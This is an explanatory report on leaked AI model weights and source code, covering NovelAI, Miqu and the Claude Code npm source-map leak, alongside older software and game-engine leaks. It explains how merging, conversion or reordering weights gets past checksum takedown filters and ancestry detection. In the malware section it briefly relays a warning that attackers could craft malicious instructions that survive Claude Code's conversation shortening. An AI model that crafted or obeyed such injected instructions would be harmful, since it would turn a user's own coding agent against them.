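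The ban did very little to slow the interface's development. Stability AI didn't ask GitHub to remove it. On 13 October the main Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit dropped it from a pinned guide. But the developer kept adding features, and by late November was adapting it to the next version of Stable Diffusion.

### How merging carries weights into new models

A leaked model can also persist inside other models. The easiest way to put it there is merging, which averages the weights of two related models one by one:

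new weights = a × model A + (1 − a) × model B

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of model A goes into the mixture. Real image models have around a billion weights, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Here a is 0.7:

| | Model A | Model B | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.44 |
| Second weight | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.7 × (−0.20) + 0.3 × 0.40 = −0.02 |
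| Third weight | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × (−0.10) = 0.04 |

Hosts usually block a known file by its checksum, a hash of the whole file that changes completely if even one byte does. A merge produces weights that appear in neither parent, so the merged file passes any filter that looks for the original's checksum. Converting the leaked file to another format or quantising it would also defeat the filter, but a merge is a new model with its own name and style, so people have reasons to want it besides avoiding a takedown.

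Averaging two unrelated models would produce rubbish. Merging works when both models started from the same base, because their weights are then still close together. If S stands for Stable Diffusion's weights, and dA and dB for the changes that two teams made to them by further training, the formula becomes:

new weights = S + a × dA + (1 − a) × dB

The merged model keeps the base unchanged and gets a share of what each team added. A merge requires no training and takes minutes on an ordinary computer, so hobbyists made a great many, often from models that were already merges.

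The leaked share shrinks each time somebody mixes in a model with no NovelAI in it. After three rounds of equal mixing, an eighth of NovelAI's contribution is left. The share doesn't halve each round if the other model also descends from the leak, which would have been common if people mostly mixed a few of the leaked model's descendants.

### Anything and AbyssOrangeMix

Two popular families of anime models, Anything and AbyssOrangeMix, are the best-documented descendants. Much of the documentation, however, consists of complaints from strangers.

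A Hugging Face user, apparently mamoretyosakukenho, posted a complaint about version 3 of the Anything model, titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"). The user reproduced Anlatan's two notices to Google, stated that the model's publisher had confessed, and warned in the title of a $500,000 fine. Other users asked whether the poster worked for Anlatan, called the post spam, and pointed out that NovelAI had trained on other people's art. Their doubts were reasonable. The notices concern people distributing NovelAI's own files through Colab, and neither mentions the Anything model, so they don't show what went into it.

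An account named crackedNovelailLEAKmodel complained about Anything version 4, saying in the complaint's title that the leaked file was mixed in. The title also includes the name AbyssOrangeMix2, which would fit with hobbyists mixing one descendant into another.

The complaints about AbyssOrangeMix are better supported. The account githubLEAKnovelai objected that the model's merge recipe, the list of ingredients and proportions, named the leaked NovelAI file. The recipe is good evidence because it comes from the model's maker, who knows what went in and gains little by falsely admitting to using stolen weights. Another account, ryuuusyutumodelleaked, cited the notices to Google again in the discussion *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*, which the publisher of AbyssOrangeMix closed. The comment itself is hidden.

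All of these accounts use the same few arguments, and three have names that are just announcements of a leak, so they may well belong to one person. Nothing in the complaints suggests that they came from Anlatan. The company's notices to Google and GitHub targeted its own files and links to them, which are much easier to identify than a merge.

### Did most anime models descend from the leak?

Hobbyists often say that nearly all the anime models of late 2022 and 2023 came from NovelAI's weights. This is plausible for popular merges such as Anything and AbyssOrangeMix, and anyone who mixed one of them into a new model passed on whatever NovelAI weights it contained. But a few famous examples can't show what proportion of all anime models came from those weights.

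Missing documentation is the main difficulty in estimating how many models descend from the leak. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no information about their parents. Suppose 400 of 1,000 anime models named their parents, and 240 of those named NovelAI or one of its descendants. The true share could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the other 600 used the leak, to 84%, if they all did. The missing information probably isn't random, since someone who used stolen weights has a reason not to name them.

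Model makers could also work without NovelAI's weights. They could use Waifu Diffusion, an anime model that hobbyists had trained from Stable Diffusion and released openly before the breach, or train directly on anime pictures.

The answer also depends on what counts as descent. A model that is 70% NovelAI and one that is only 2% NovelAI after several merges both descend from NovelAI, but the second would look and behave almost the same without it. So many of the most widely used anime models of the period likely contained leaked weights, but it hasn't been proven that most of the models did.

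### Reading ancestry from the weights

Weights can fill in some of the missing documentation. Further training changes a model's weights only slightly compared with the distance between two models that started separately, so related models remain recognisably similar. Horwitz and colleagues measured the average distance between the weights of 21 related models and found that it almost perfectly tracked the number of links between them on the family tree, where each link is one model trained from another.

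The distance between two models alone doesn't show which came first. To work out the order, the researchers counted unusually large and small weights, which become more common during a model's original training and less common when somebody later specialises it. They combined this count with distance to rebuild whole family trees. However, these trees give each model only one parent, so they can't represent a merged model, which has at least two.

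In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) present a tool that recovers the proportions of a merge by reversing the merging formula. In the small example above, the difference between models A and B is (0.20, −0.60, 0.20), and the difference between the merged model and B is (0.14, −0.42, 0.14). Each number in the second list is exactly 0.7 times the matching number in the first, so *a* must have been 0.7. With real models the match isn't exact, so the tool finds the proportions that fit best.

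The calculation has to use differences between weights, because the parents of a merge are all nearly identical to their shared base, which makes their proportions hard to work out from the raw weights. Subtracting the base, or another parent, removes most of what the parents have in common. The tool also requires the proportions to add up to one.

It reads only a fixed sample of positions, the same ones in every model of the same shape. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the sample is between 100 and 300 megabytes, while the full weights are about 15 gigabytes. Averaging works the same way on a sample as on the full set of weights, so a merged model's sample mixes its parents' samples in the same proportions as the full model mixes their weights.

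Bin Adil and Aamir first tested whether the tool could pick out a single parent. They compared each of 13 language models, whose makers had documented their origins, with eight possible parents. The tool ranked the true parent first all 13 times. It raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between models from different families.

They then tested merges whose makers had published the recipe. For one model, NeuralPipe, the maker had varied the proportions from layer to layer, and the recovered proportions followed the published curve for one set of layers with a correlation of 0.999. For Monarch, a merge of three models, the results were:

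| Ingredient | Published share | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| First parent | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second parent | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third parent | 0.30 | 0.291 |

Even so, the tool did not certify Monarch as a merge. Two of the parents were very similar, and the merging method had added random noise, so the mixture explained the weights only a little better than one parent alone. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold high on purpose, because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed detection.

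The tool's largest limitation for a company in Anlatan's position is that it needs a list of candidate parents. In a test on AlphaMonarch, a descendant of Monarch, the tool assigned 100% to the true parent when that parent was on the list. When the parent was left off, the tool assigned 44% to a grandparent, which reflects distant ancestry, not how the model was made. Anlatan could give a host a sample of its own weights for the comparison, and this would leak very little because the sample is too small to run as a model. An investigator without the leaked file would have nothing to compare against.

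A determined person can also hide a model's origin. Reordering or rotating the weights in the right way preserves the model's behaviour but defeats three of the tool's four measures. Distillation, training a new model to imitate another's outputs, leaves no trace in the weights. modelDNA covers language models. Merging uses the same arithmetic in image models, so the method should carry over to Anything and AbyssOrangeMix, but someone would have to adapt it first.

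Scanning every repository on Hugging Face would be a large but feasible job. The site had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and each scan takes about two minutes, so scanning them all would take 11 years on one machine or roughly 40 days on a hundred.

### Miqu

The next prominent leak came from a customer. On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model with 70 billion parameters to Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. The upload didn't identify the model's developer, but the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. VentureBeat reported that people guessed "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised".

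Miqu was very good for a model that anyone could download. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in early user tests, and on one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on 31 January. An "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had released a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had quickly retrained Meta's Llama 2 to have something to offer its first customers, and finished the main training on the day it released its own first model, in September 2023.

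Mensch didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the files. A comment under the upload suggested only that the poster "might consider attribution".

A watermark in this setting is a hidden mark that distinguishes one customer's copy of a model from another's. The supplier might alter a few weights in a pattern that doesn't affect quality, or train the model to give a particular answer to a secret question. Ten yes-or-no marks are enough to distinguish 1,024 customers. If a copy turns up in public, the supplier can check the marks to identify whose it was.

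Mensch didn't explain how Mistral's watermark worked or say whether the company used it to find the source. It may have, since Mensch could already describe the leaker three days after the upload, but the customer could also have admitted the leak. The watermark didn't stop the employee, who may not have known about it, and it can't bring copies back. A more careful leaker could try to blur the marks by using the same merging formula to average two customers' copies.

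Watermarks are probably more useful as a deterrent, if the supplier tells customers about them. Every customer who holds a copy is another possible source of a leak. If each of 20 customers had a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about a third.

**Copies and derivatives.** The leaked files were easy to run but awkward to modify, because most tools for further training and merging expected 16-bit weights. Within days another user had converted them to that format, so hobbyists could now modify the model. VentureBeat quoted a researcher who called the result a good "unquantized version", but conversion can't restore the precision that quantisation removed. If quantisation rounded a weight of 0.437 to 0.45, the converted file contains 0.4500. At 16 bits per weight the model takes up 140 gigabytes, about four times its size at 4 bits, with no gain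 in quality.

Since Miqu was a retrained Llama 2, people could merge it with the many other models built from the largest Llama 2. Midnight Miqu, a model for writing fiction, came from one such merge.

Some users asked Hugging Face to act. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion attached to the original upload, one user argued for removing the model out of respect for Mistral, and warned that leaving it up might discourage other companies from releasing theirs. Most replies were mocking. One person invited the user to report the ethical concerns "to my download folder", another promised to upload the model again if it disappeared, and a third was already sharing it by torrent.

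On 7 February, BarraHome posted a similar complaint about the converted copy in a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, writing that somebody had stolen the model from Mistral. BarraHome closed the discussion the same day. The converted copy was still online ten days after the leak and eventually had 219 likes. The original upload was still online after Mensch's statement, and The Decoder saw no sign that Mistral planned to have it removed.

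### What the leaks cost NovelAI and Mistral

Anlatan and Mistral responded so differently mainly because of what each had lost. NovelAI's image model was Anlatan's newest product, only days old, and the leak let anyone with a suitable graphics card use it without a subscription. Mistral's model was a stopgap that the company had already shared with several customers and was about to replace.

Anlatan had a good reason to send notices even if it couldn't eliminate the weights. Many potential customers would have tried a free copy if it were one click away, but not if they had to follow a guide full of dead links. The notices about Colab were probably the most useful, because people who needed Google's hardware to run the model were the most likely to pay for a website that ran it for them. It's hard to say how many subscribers Anlatan lost to the leak, since it is a private company. It stayed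 in business, and people without the hardware to run the model or the patience to set it up still had a reason to pay.

Mistral had less to gain from removing Miqu. Users had already promised to re-upload it, and Mistral, which had released some of its own models by torrent, relied on the goodwill of the same people. A copyright takedown would also have been awkward, because there were doubts about whether copyright protects weights at all, and these weights had started as Meta's. Mensch asked for attribution instead, which got him credit for a model that came close to GPT-4 on some tests, and he told readers to "stay tuned" for better ones.

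The leak put some of Mistral's sales at risk. In some early tests Miqu outperformed Mistral Medium, which the company was then selling access to, so a customer with enough hardware could have run Miqu instead of paying for access. The risk was short-lived because Mistral released a stronger model, Mistral Large, on 26 February, four weeks after the leak.

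## Leaked source code, from Windows to Claude Code

People learn very little from reading model weights, so those who wanted to benefit from LLaMA or Miqu had to keep the weights or build something from them. But a programmer who reads source code can write a new program that does the same job, which is much harder for the owner to remove than a copy. A rewrite of Claude Code appeared almost immediately after its source code leaked on 31 March 2026.

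Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant. It runs on a developer's computer, sends requests to Anthropic's models over the internet, and carries out the steps in their responses, such as editing a file or running a command. Developers call the software around a model a harness. The leak exposed the harness but no model weights.

### A source map in an npm package

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript programs. Before a program is published, a tool called a bundler packs its source files together, removes the comments and shortens the names, so that a function called checkPermission might become "a". This makes the program hard to read and its error messages nearly useless. A source map lets the program's own developers interpret those messages by matching each position in the packed program to a position in the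 original files. It may also contain the full text of those files. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) notes that a map discloses everything if it includes this text, but little if it has only the positions.

Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a 59.8-megabyte source map containing about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code. Nobody had to break in, and a short script could turn the map back into a folder of source files. Xie blames a missing or incomplete list of files to exclude from the package, along with a known bug in Bun, which Anthropic used to bundle the code. According to PiunikaWeb, Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, told users that the release process had a few manual steps and that staff had got one of them wrong. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally made close to 3,000 other files public days earlier,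 including a draft announcement of a new model.

Security researcher Chaofan Shou spotted the map and announced it on X. The post drew more than 28.8 million views, according to The Hacker News (2026). At one gigabit per second, the file takes about half a second to copy. Complete copies were on GitHub within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the version from npm, but anyone who had already installed it had the map on their disk.

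Reports of how many copies people made vary widely. *Inside Claude Code* gives more than 40,000 forks before the removal, while The Hacker News found a repository still online with 82,000. These were probably different repositories at different times. Forking takes one click, so many of the people who did it may never have opened the code. wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* reports that people also archived the code on decentralised platforms that don't respond to takedown notices, which made those copies the hardest to remove.

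### 8,100 repositories, then 97

After Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice, GitHub applied its rule for large fork networks and disabled about 8,100 repositories. Developers who had never touched the leaked code complained. PiunikaWeb described one disabled fork that held only documentation, examples and add-on instructions, and another whose owner had only proposed an edit to one of Anthropic's public files.

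The mistake came from how GitHub groups repositories. Anthropic has a public Claude Code repository, which anyone may fork. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak With 8,000 Copyright Takedowns* quotes a statement in which Anthropic said the repository named in its notice was part of the public repository's fork network. Somebody had apparently forked the public project and put the leaked source into the fork. GitHub therefore grouped thousands of lawful forks with the leak.

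Anthropic soon withdrew most of its claim, narrowing it to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Those 97 are about 1.2% of the repositories GitHub had disabled. Some of the others may have contained leaked files too, so the exact number disabled by mistake is unknown.

Coverage of the leak has nevertheless kept using the larger figure. Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had forced the removal of more than 8,000 copies and adaptations, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* repeats it. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, gives the same number as a count of notices, although GitHub had applied a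 single notice to a network of that size.

Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the takedown an abuse of the DMCA. Cherny replied that taking down the lawful forks was unintentional. Under US law, the sender of a false notice owes damages only if it knew the claim was false, so a company that makes an honest mistake of this kind loses little besides goodwill.

Anthropic had faced a smaller version of this a year earlier, when Claude Code was a research preview. On 10 March 2025 it complained about two projects. One was a popular repository of Claude Code's source. Anthropic listed about 190 of its forks, and GitHub disabled the whole network of 438 repositories. The other was OpenAGI, whose maker had extracted the code from the official package and removed the login, so people could use the program with only an Anthropic API key (a code that identifies a paying customer's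 software). Anthropic listed OpenAGI and 11 forks. According to GitHub (2025), people were still forking the project when the notice arrived, and the takedown covered 15 repositories.

Five of the 11 accounts listed as having forked OpenAGI are also on the larger project's list of forks. Some of the copying in 2025 therefore came from the same enthusiasts, and adding up forks across projects would count them twice.

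### Claw-code

The best-known rewrite of the leaked code is claw-code, by the Korean developer Sigrid Jin. Jin, writing as instructkr (2026) in *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, described waking at 4 a.m. on 31 March to a phone full of messages about the leak. Jin's girlfriend worried that Anthropic might sue over the code on Jin's computer. Jin then used Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language, Python, and published the result before sunrise. By Jin's account, the project had 50,000 stars two hours later.

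The early version could do little more than print a summary of the rewriting work and lists of the original's parts. Jin acknowledged that it was not yet a working replacement for Claude Code. Tens of thousands of people had starred the project while it was still mainly a plan with a good story about its origin.

The repository had also held the leaked code itself. Jin wrote that the project no longer tracked the "exposed snapshot" because of legal and ethical doubts. Removing files this way doesn't remove them from earlier forks. The repository that The Hacker News found with 84,000 stars may well have been claw-code, since very few projects get that many stars in a day.

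A rewrite like this is harder to remove than a copy. An owner can find copies by searching for lines of the original, but a translation into Python may share no lines with it. The owner then has to explain what the rewriter took, and a host's staff can't settle that by comparing two files. The rewriter also has a better case for a counter-notice, which would leave the owner to sue or see the project return. Other people can also produce rewrites in other languages, and each one needs its own comparison.

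AI has made rewriting software much faster. By the time a team had rewritten Claude Code by hand, the original would have changed. Using Codex, Jin had a rough first version in a few hours, and a version in Rust, a faster language, was already under way.

Claw-code was still online at the end of April, when Jenkins wrote about it, and by July it had around 100,000 stars. The later version is a real program that sends a user's request to a model and acts on the answer, but it requires an API key from Anthropic, OpenAI or another supplier. The most important complement to the leaked code was the model, which Anthropic continued to sell. UltraWorkers, which maintains the program, describes it in *Claw Code* as "closer to a museum exhibit than a product pitch" and directs people with work to do to two other tools.

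### Is the rewrite legal?

Jin called claw-code a clean-room rewrite. In a clean-room rewrite, one team studies the original program and writes down what it does, and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from that description. If the two programs are alike, the second team can't have copied. Jin had read the leaked code before starting, so claw-code doesn't fit this definition. Some Slashdot commenters argued that a different rewrite, in Rust, did fit it, because one AI agent wrote the description and another wrote the code. No court has decided whether two runs of an AI system count as two teams.

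Anthropic would have a fairly strong case on the facts. Copyright covers translations as well as exact copies, and rewriting a TypeScript program in Python can be a form of translation. Jin has publicly described studying the original. According to the project's documentation, the rewrite reproduces the original's main subsystem names and its lists of commands and tools. The project also includes a command for comparing the rewrite with a local copy of the leaked archive, which would probably hurt its defense in court.

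But copyright doesn't protect how a program works. The leading American case, which Jenkins cites, is *Computer Associates v. Altai* from 1992. A programmer at Altai had used code from a former employer. When Altai found out, it had programmers who had never seen that code rewrite the affected parts. The court awarded damages for the first version and found no copyright infringement in the second. It compared the programs only after setting aside general ideas, anything dictated by efficiency or by other software, and material that was already public. A court making the same comparison might set aside much of what Jin reproduced, such as the division into subsystems and the list of tools.

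AI wrote most of Claude Code, which is another difficulty for Anthropic because US copyright requires a human author. The same requirement came up in the dispute over LLaMA's weights. Jenkins cites a report that the AI-written share was around 90%, and Cherny had said that Claude Code wrote all of his contributions. Anthropic could reply that its engineers used Claude as a tool and made the creative decisions, but it would have to show which decisions they made and where in the code.

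This weakness matters much more against a rewrite than against a copy. If people wrote only a tenth of the 512,000 lines, a full copy would still contain about 51,000 lines that Anthropic owns, enough for a takedown notice. To win against a rewrite, Anthropic would have to show that a person created some of what survived the translation into another programming language. Jin has a similar problem, since Codex wrote claw-code. Jenkins thinks claw-code probably lacks the originality to count as an independent work, which would make it a derivative of Claude Code.

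Trade-secret law can protect code that no human wrote, but only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Anthropic published this code itself. It could argue that one packaging mistake shouldn't end protection after years of care, but someone who installed an official package and looked inside did nothing obviously improper.

An infringement claim against claw-code would also be awkward for Anthropic in its other lawsuits. AI companies argue that it is lawful to learn from copyrighted text and produce something new, and authors' lawyers could quote an Anthropic brief that argued the opposite. Anthropic had not acted against the rewrite by the end of April. Jenkins calls the project "legally untested", and it will probably remain so unless someone makes substantial money from it.

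### Malware with the leak's name on it

Criminals could use the publicity to spread malware without having the code itself. Within 24 hours of the leak, somebody was offering fake copies on GitHub, according to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*. People searching for the leaked code could find a convincing project page near the top of Google's results and download an archive from it. Running the program inside installed Vidar, which steals saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

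The same operation had been running since at least February, and Trend Micro found that it had disguised the same malware as more than 25 products, including video tools and a trading bot. Without the leak, the criminals would have used another product's name that week. The leak probably increased the number of victims, especially among people already willing to run a stranger's copy of stolen software, but Trend Micro gives no count.

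Most of the new repositories weren't malicious. Trend Micro found 104 projects created within a week of the leak under related names and confirmed two as malicious. The Hacker News first reported that an attacker had registered five npm packages under the names of Claude Code's internal components, so that people who tried to build the leaked code would download them, but later added that Anthropic had apparently reserved the names to prevent such an attack.

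The leaked code might also help attackers find weaknesses in Claude Code. Straiker, an AI security company, warned that attackers could study how the program shortens long conversations and write malicious instructions that survive the shortening. This is plausible, and people had already used leaked Microsoft source code to find weaknesses in 2004.

### RC4, Windows and Twitter

The leaked code with the largest known effect was RC4, an encryption method short enough to fit on a page. Ron Rivest designed it in 1987, and RSA Data Security sold it as a trade secret. In September 1994 someone anonymously posted source code for it to the Cypherpunks mailing list, and it spread from there to public discussion groups. People who had licensed RC4 ran the leaked code and their own copies and got the same output.

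RC4 keeps a table of the 256 possible values of a byte and shuffles it according to the key. It then repeatedly swaps two entries and uses their sum to pick a third, which becomes the next byte of output. The sender combines these bytes with the message, and a recipient with the same key generates the same bytes and removes them. After reading a description, a competent programmer could write this in an afternoon without looking at the leaked code again.

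RSA warned of legal action, but it had no practical way to make the method secret again. It had no patent on RC4, and its copyright covered only its own program. It owned the name, so many programmers called their versions ARCFOUR or "alleged RC4". RC4 later protected a large share of the web's encrypted traffic and early Wi-Fi networks. The leak was only partly responsible, because major companies such as Netscape had licensed RC4 anyway. The leak mattered most for free software, whose authors could now include RC4 without paying RSA. Publication also let researchers look for flaws, and they found enough that the internet's standards body banned RC4 from encrypted web connections in 2015.

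In February 2004, parts of the source code of Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 appeared on file-sharing networks. Within days, someone who had read the code published a flaw in an old version of Internet Explorer that a malicious image could exploit. Microsoft called in the FBI and sent warning letters to people sharing the files. A US court later sentenced a Connecticut man to two years in prison for selling copies, but the files continued to circulate.

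A second leak, in September 2020, included most of the source code of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. It spread by torrent from 4chan, as LLaMA did in 2023, and hobbyists soon compiled much of it into working software. Microsoft had already stopped supporting both systems for ordinary customers, so the leak threatened few sales. The code was still somewhat useful to attackers, because newer versions of Windows contain old code and some organisations were still running XP.

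Wine's developers, who had the most obvious lawful use for the leaked Windows source code, refused to look at it. Wine is a free program that runs Windows software on other systems by imitating the functions Windows provides. The leaked code would have answered many of the developers' questions, but Wine's guidelines bar contributions from anyone who has seen Windows source code.

The rule makes sense because American courts, which seldom have a witness to copying, infer it from the accused person's access to the original and substantial similarity between the two works. Two programmers who separately write a function for the same small task will often produce similar code, which is lawful as long as neither copied. A developer who has read the leak can no longer convincingly show that they didn't copy. One such contributor could create legal doubt about years of other people's work and about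 the companies that ship Wine in their products.

In 2006, a developer alleged that some of the code in ReactOS, a project to build a free operating system compatible with Windows, came from disassembling Windows. The project halted contributions and audited its files, although Microsoft had not sued.

**Twitter.** In March 2023 Twitter found parts of its source code on GitHub, uploaded by a user called FreeSpeechEnthusiast, a name that mocked the company's owner, Elon Musk. GitHub removed the repository after a takedown notice. Twitter also asked a court for a subpoena, as Tech Newsday's *GitHub removes Twitter’s source code repository after DCMA request* (2023) describes. It wanted the uploader's contact details and internet addresses, and the history of who had uploaded, downloaded or viewed the code. The DMCA lets a copyright owner obtain a subpoena to identify an alleged infringer without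 first filing a lawsuit.

GitHub didn't say whether anyone had copied the code before the removal, and no prominent project used it afterward. The removal may have stopped the code from spreading, or few people may have wanted it. Code for running a social network isn't much use without the servers, the data and above all the users. Twitter's request for records identifying downloaders as well as the uploader could also have deterred people who were worried about losing their jobs.

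### What rivals gained from Claude Code

In the week of the leak, The Decoder wrote that competitors now had a blueprint for Claude Code. Tech Policy Press suggested that competitors could compare the leaked code with their own and close the gap. The best later evidence is *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of 11 AI agents as of July. An April edition covered eight of them, so the study could track how those eight changed in the three months after the leak.

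Some rivals did become more like Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hooks, which are points where a user's program can intervene before or after the agent acts. It also added a tool for importing a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands, an open-source agent, added the ability to read Claude Code's plugins.

None of this required the leak, and Barbaste and colleagues don't attribute it to one. Users type the names of hooks into their settings and write plugins themselves, so a competitor can learn both without seeing the source code. Competitors' obvious motive was to make it easy for customers to switch.

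Copying of hidden parts would be better evidence. One such part controls which actions can run at the same time. In the leaked version, Claude Code marks each tool as safe or unsafe to run alongside others. In July OpenHands hadn't copied this method. It was using a more detailed one, which makes one action wait for another only if both need the same file or other resource.

There may have been little to gain from the leaked code. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program, has a harness of roughly 100 lines, and its reported scores on a standard programming test are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough because the developers reported their own scores and used different models. But the scores suggest that performance depends mostly on the model, and that the additional half a million lines in a product mostly make it safer, more convenient and easier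 to extend.

The leaked code also went out of date quickly. By July Anthropic had reached version 2.1.206, while outsiders still had only the source code of 2.1.88. The details of unreleased features were probably the most valuable part for a competitor, and also the first to go out of date. They included two ideas that a competitor could use without copying any code: KAIROS, a mode in which Claude Code keeps working in the background, and a method of inserting fake tools to mislead competitors who train on Claude Code's output.

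### Who uses leaked code when firms fear liability

A large software company that copies leaked code takes a serious risk for a modest saving. It has enough money to be worth suing, and a court can order it to hand over old versions of its programs and its engineers' messages. Its customers and investors may also want a guarantee that it owns what it sells. It can usually afford to write its own version, so it makes sense to tell its engineers to stay away from the leak.

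Most known users of these leaks are people who are harder to sue or have less to lose. They include hobbyists who compiled Windows XP, a developer who wrote claw-code overnight, and criminals who were already breaking the law. Researchers fall somewhere in between, since describing leaked code in a paper is evidently less frightening than selling a product made from it. Barbaste and colleagues, some of whom work at a consulting firm's AI laboratory, openly analysed the leaked Claude Code, but they note that a similar study had left it out because Anthropic had never published the source.

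Firms can also benefit from a leak without touching it if somebody else turns it into something they can use. Programmers wrote new versions of RC4, which no patent prevented, and much of the industry eventually used the method. Claw-code could have played a similar part for coding assistants. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* says Musk's company xAI gratefully accepted it, but Jenkins reports roughly the reverse, that xAI gave Jin free use of its Grok model, which Jin said had helped a great deal with the rewrite. A rival thus supported the project while Jin bore the legal risk.

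Fear of liability deters people from copying leaked code more than from reading it. An engineer can study a leak at home, remember a good idea and propose it at work a month later, and the employer may never know where it came from. Lawsuits would be unlikely to uncover this, and copyright doesn't protect ideas. So the fact that few firms are known to have used leaked code is good evidence that few pasted it into their products, but much weaker evidence that their engineers learned nothing from it.

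## Leaked game engines

People who had Claude Code's source code lacked only access to a model, which they could buy from Anthropic or a competitor. A leaked game engine lacks several parts, and some of them aren't for sale. What people did with the engines that leaked between 2003 and 2026 depended largely on which of the missing parts they could get.

### What an engine needs

A game needs art files as well as an engine. These files hold the shapes, textures, sounds and maps that artists made for that game, and they usually take up far more space than the code. Once a game is on sale, they are also the easiest part to obtain, because every buyer has a copy. The re3 project, which rebuilt the code of Grand Theft Auto III by reverse engineering rather than from a leak, relies on this. Its program contains none of the game's art, so players have to unpack it into the folder of a copy they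 own.

Turning source code into a running game also takes build tools. A large game may compile only with certain compiler versions, libraries from other companies, and scripts that run on the studio's own machines. A console version also needs the console maker's software development kit (SDK), which normally goes only to approved developers.

Online play depends on servers that hold accounts, match players and check the data each player's copy of the game sends. A thief who has the server code still doesn't have the players, and the studio can refuse connections from any version it didn't publish.

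### Half-Life 2 and the Source engine

The first famous engine leak also included much of the game's art. In September 2003 the American company Valve was about to release Half-Life 2, a shooter built on its new Source engine. Shacknews' *Half-Life 2 Source Leak* reprints a statement by Gabe Newell, Valve's head, that somebody had been reading his email since about 11 September. Willison's *Outlook not so good* (2003) relays Valve's explanation that the intruder had used a flaw in Microsoft's email program to install software that recorded keystrokes.

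The code appeared online on 2 October. It was 100 megabytes, small enough to download in under 15 minutes on a one-megabit home connection. An unfinished version of the game followed on 7 October, according to Combine OverWiki, a fan encyclopedia. The intruder, a German fan called Axel Gembe, had taken enough art and other files for people to build a working game, according to Kotaku Australia.

Newell asked fans to help find the culprit, and the FBI joined the search. Gembe maintains that he didn't upload the code himself, and Kotaku Australia reports that nobody could stop the code from spreading once it had started.

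The best-documented users of the Half-Life 2 leak are fans who wanted to see how the game had changed during development. Combine OverWiki's *Development of Half-Life 2* counts about 1,300 maps in the leak. Fans still sort this material into "alpha" and "beta" periods, although Valve never used those labels. This is a kind of preservation, since the leak gave outsiders unfinished work that wasn't in the released game.

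A later leak of Source engine code attracted much less interest at first, and most players didn't hear of it for about two years. In April 2020, code for two of Valve's online shooters, Counter-Strike: Global Offensive and Team Fortress 2, began to circulate widely. According to Engadget's *Valve* (2020), Valve believed this was a repost of limited engine code that it had given to partners in late 2017 and that had first leaked in 2018.

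### Code for sale

Thieves offered the other three sets of code for sale before anyone released them in full.

| Owner or game | First known offer | Asking price | Known payment | Free release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Arts | June 2021 | $28 million | none | 26 July 2021 |
| CD Projekt Red | 10 February 2021 | bids from $1 million, or $7 million outright | none confirmed, though the sellers announced a sale | by June 2021 in part, more in April 2024 |
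| Grand Theft Auto V | September 2022 | offers above $10,000 | none confirmed, though people reportedly traded copies | 24 December 2023 |

According to ITPro's *EA hackers steal source code for FIFA, Battlefield game series*, hackers stole roughly 780 gigabytes of files from Electronic Arts (EA), which publishes the FIFA and Battlefield games. The files included Frostbite, the engine behind many of EA's games, along with internal tools and SDKs. EA acknowledged the theft but described the loss as a "limited amount" of code and tools, in a statement quoted by Vanian (2021) in *EA just suffered a major hack*.

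The thieves said they had bought login cookies for EA's internal chat system on a criminal marketplace, posed as an employee and talked a member of the IT staff into letting them onto the network. They found no buyer. The Record's *Hackers leak full EA data after failed extortion attempt* explains that most criminals want personal or financial data, and the stolen data was mostly source code. The thieves then tried to extort EA and asked a news outlet to deliver their demand, according to TechRadar's *Hackers ditch FIFA 21 secrets online after failed extortion attempt*. EA didn't pay. The thieves published 1.3 gigabytes as a warning on 14 July and the rest 12 days later, and the files soon spread by torrent.

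Kotaku Australia lists Frostbite among the files in the free release. The Record, which obtained a copy, describes only FIFA 21's code and tools for its servers. The release probably included Frostbite, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the theft.

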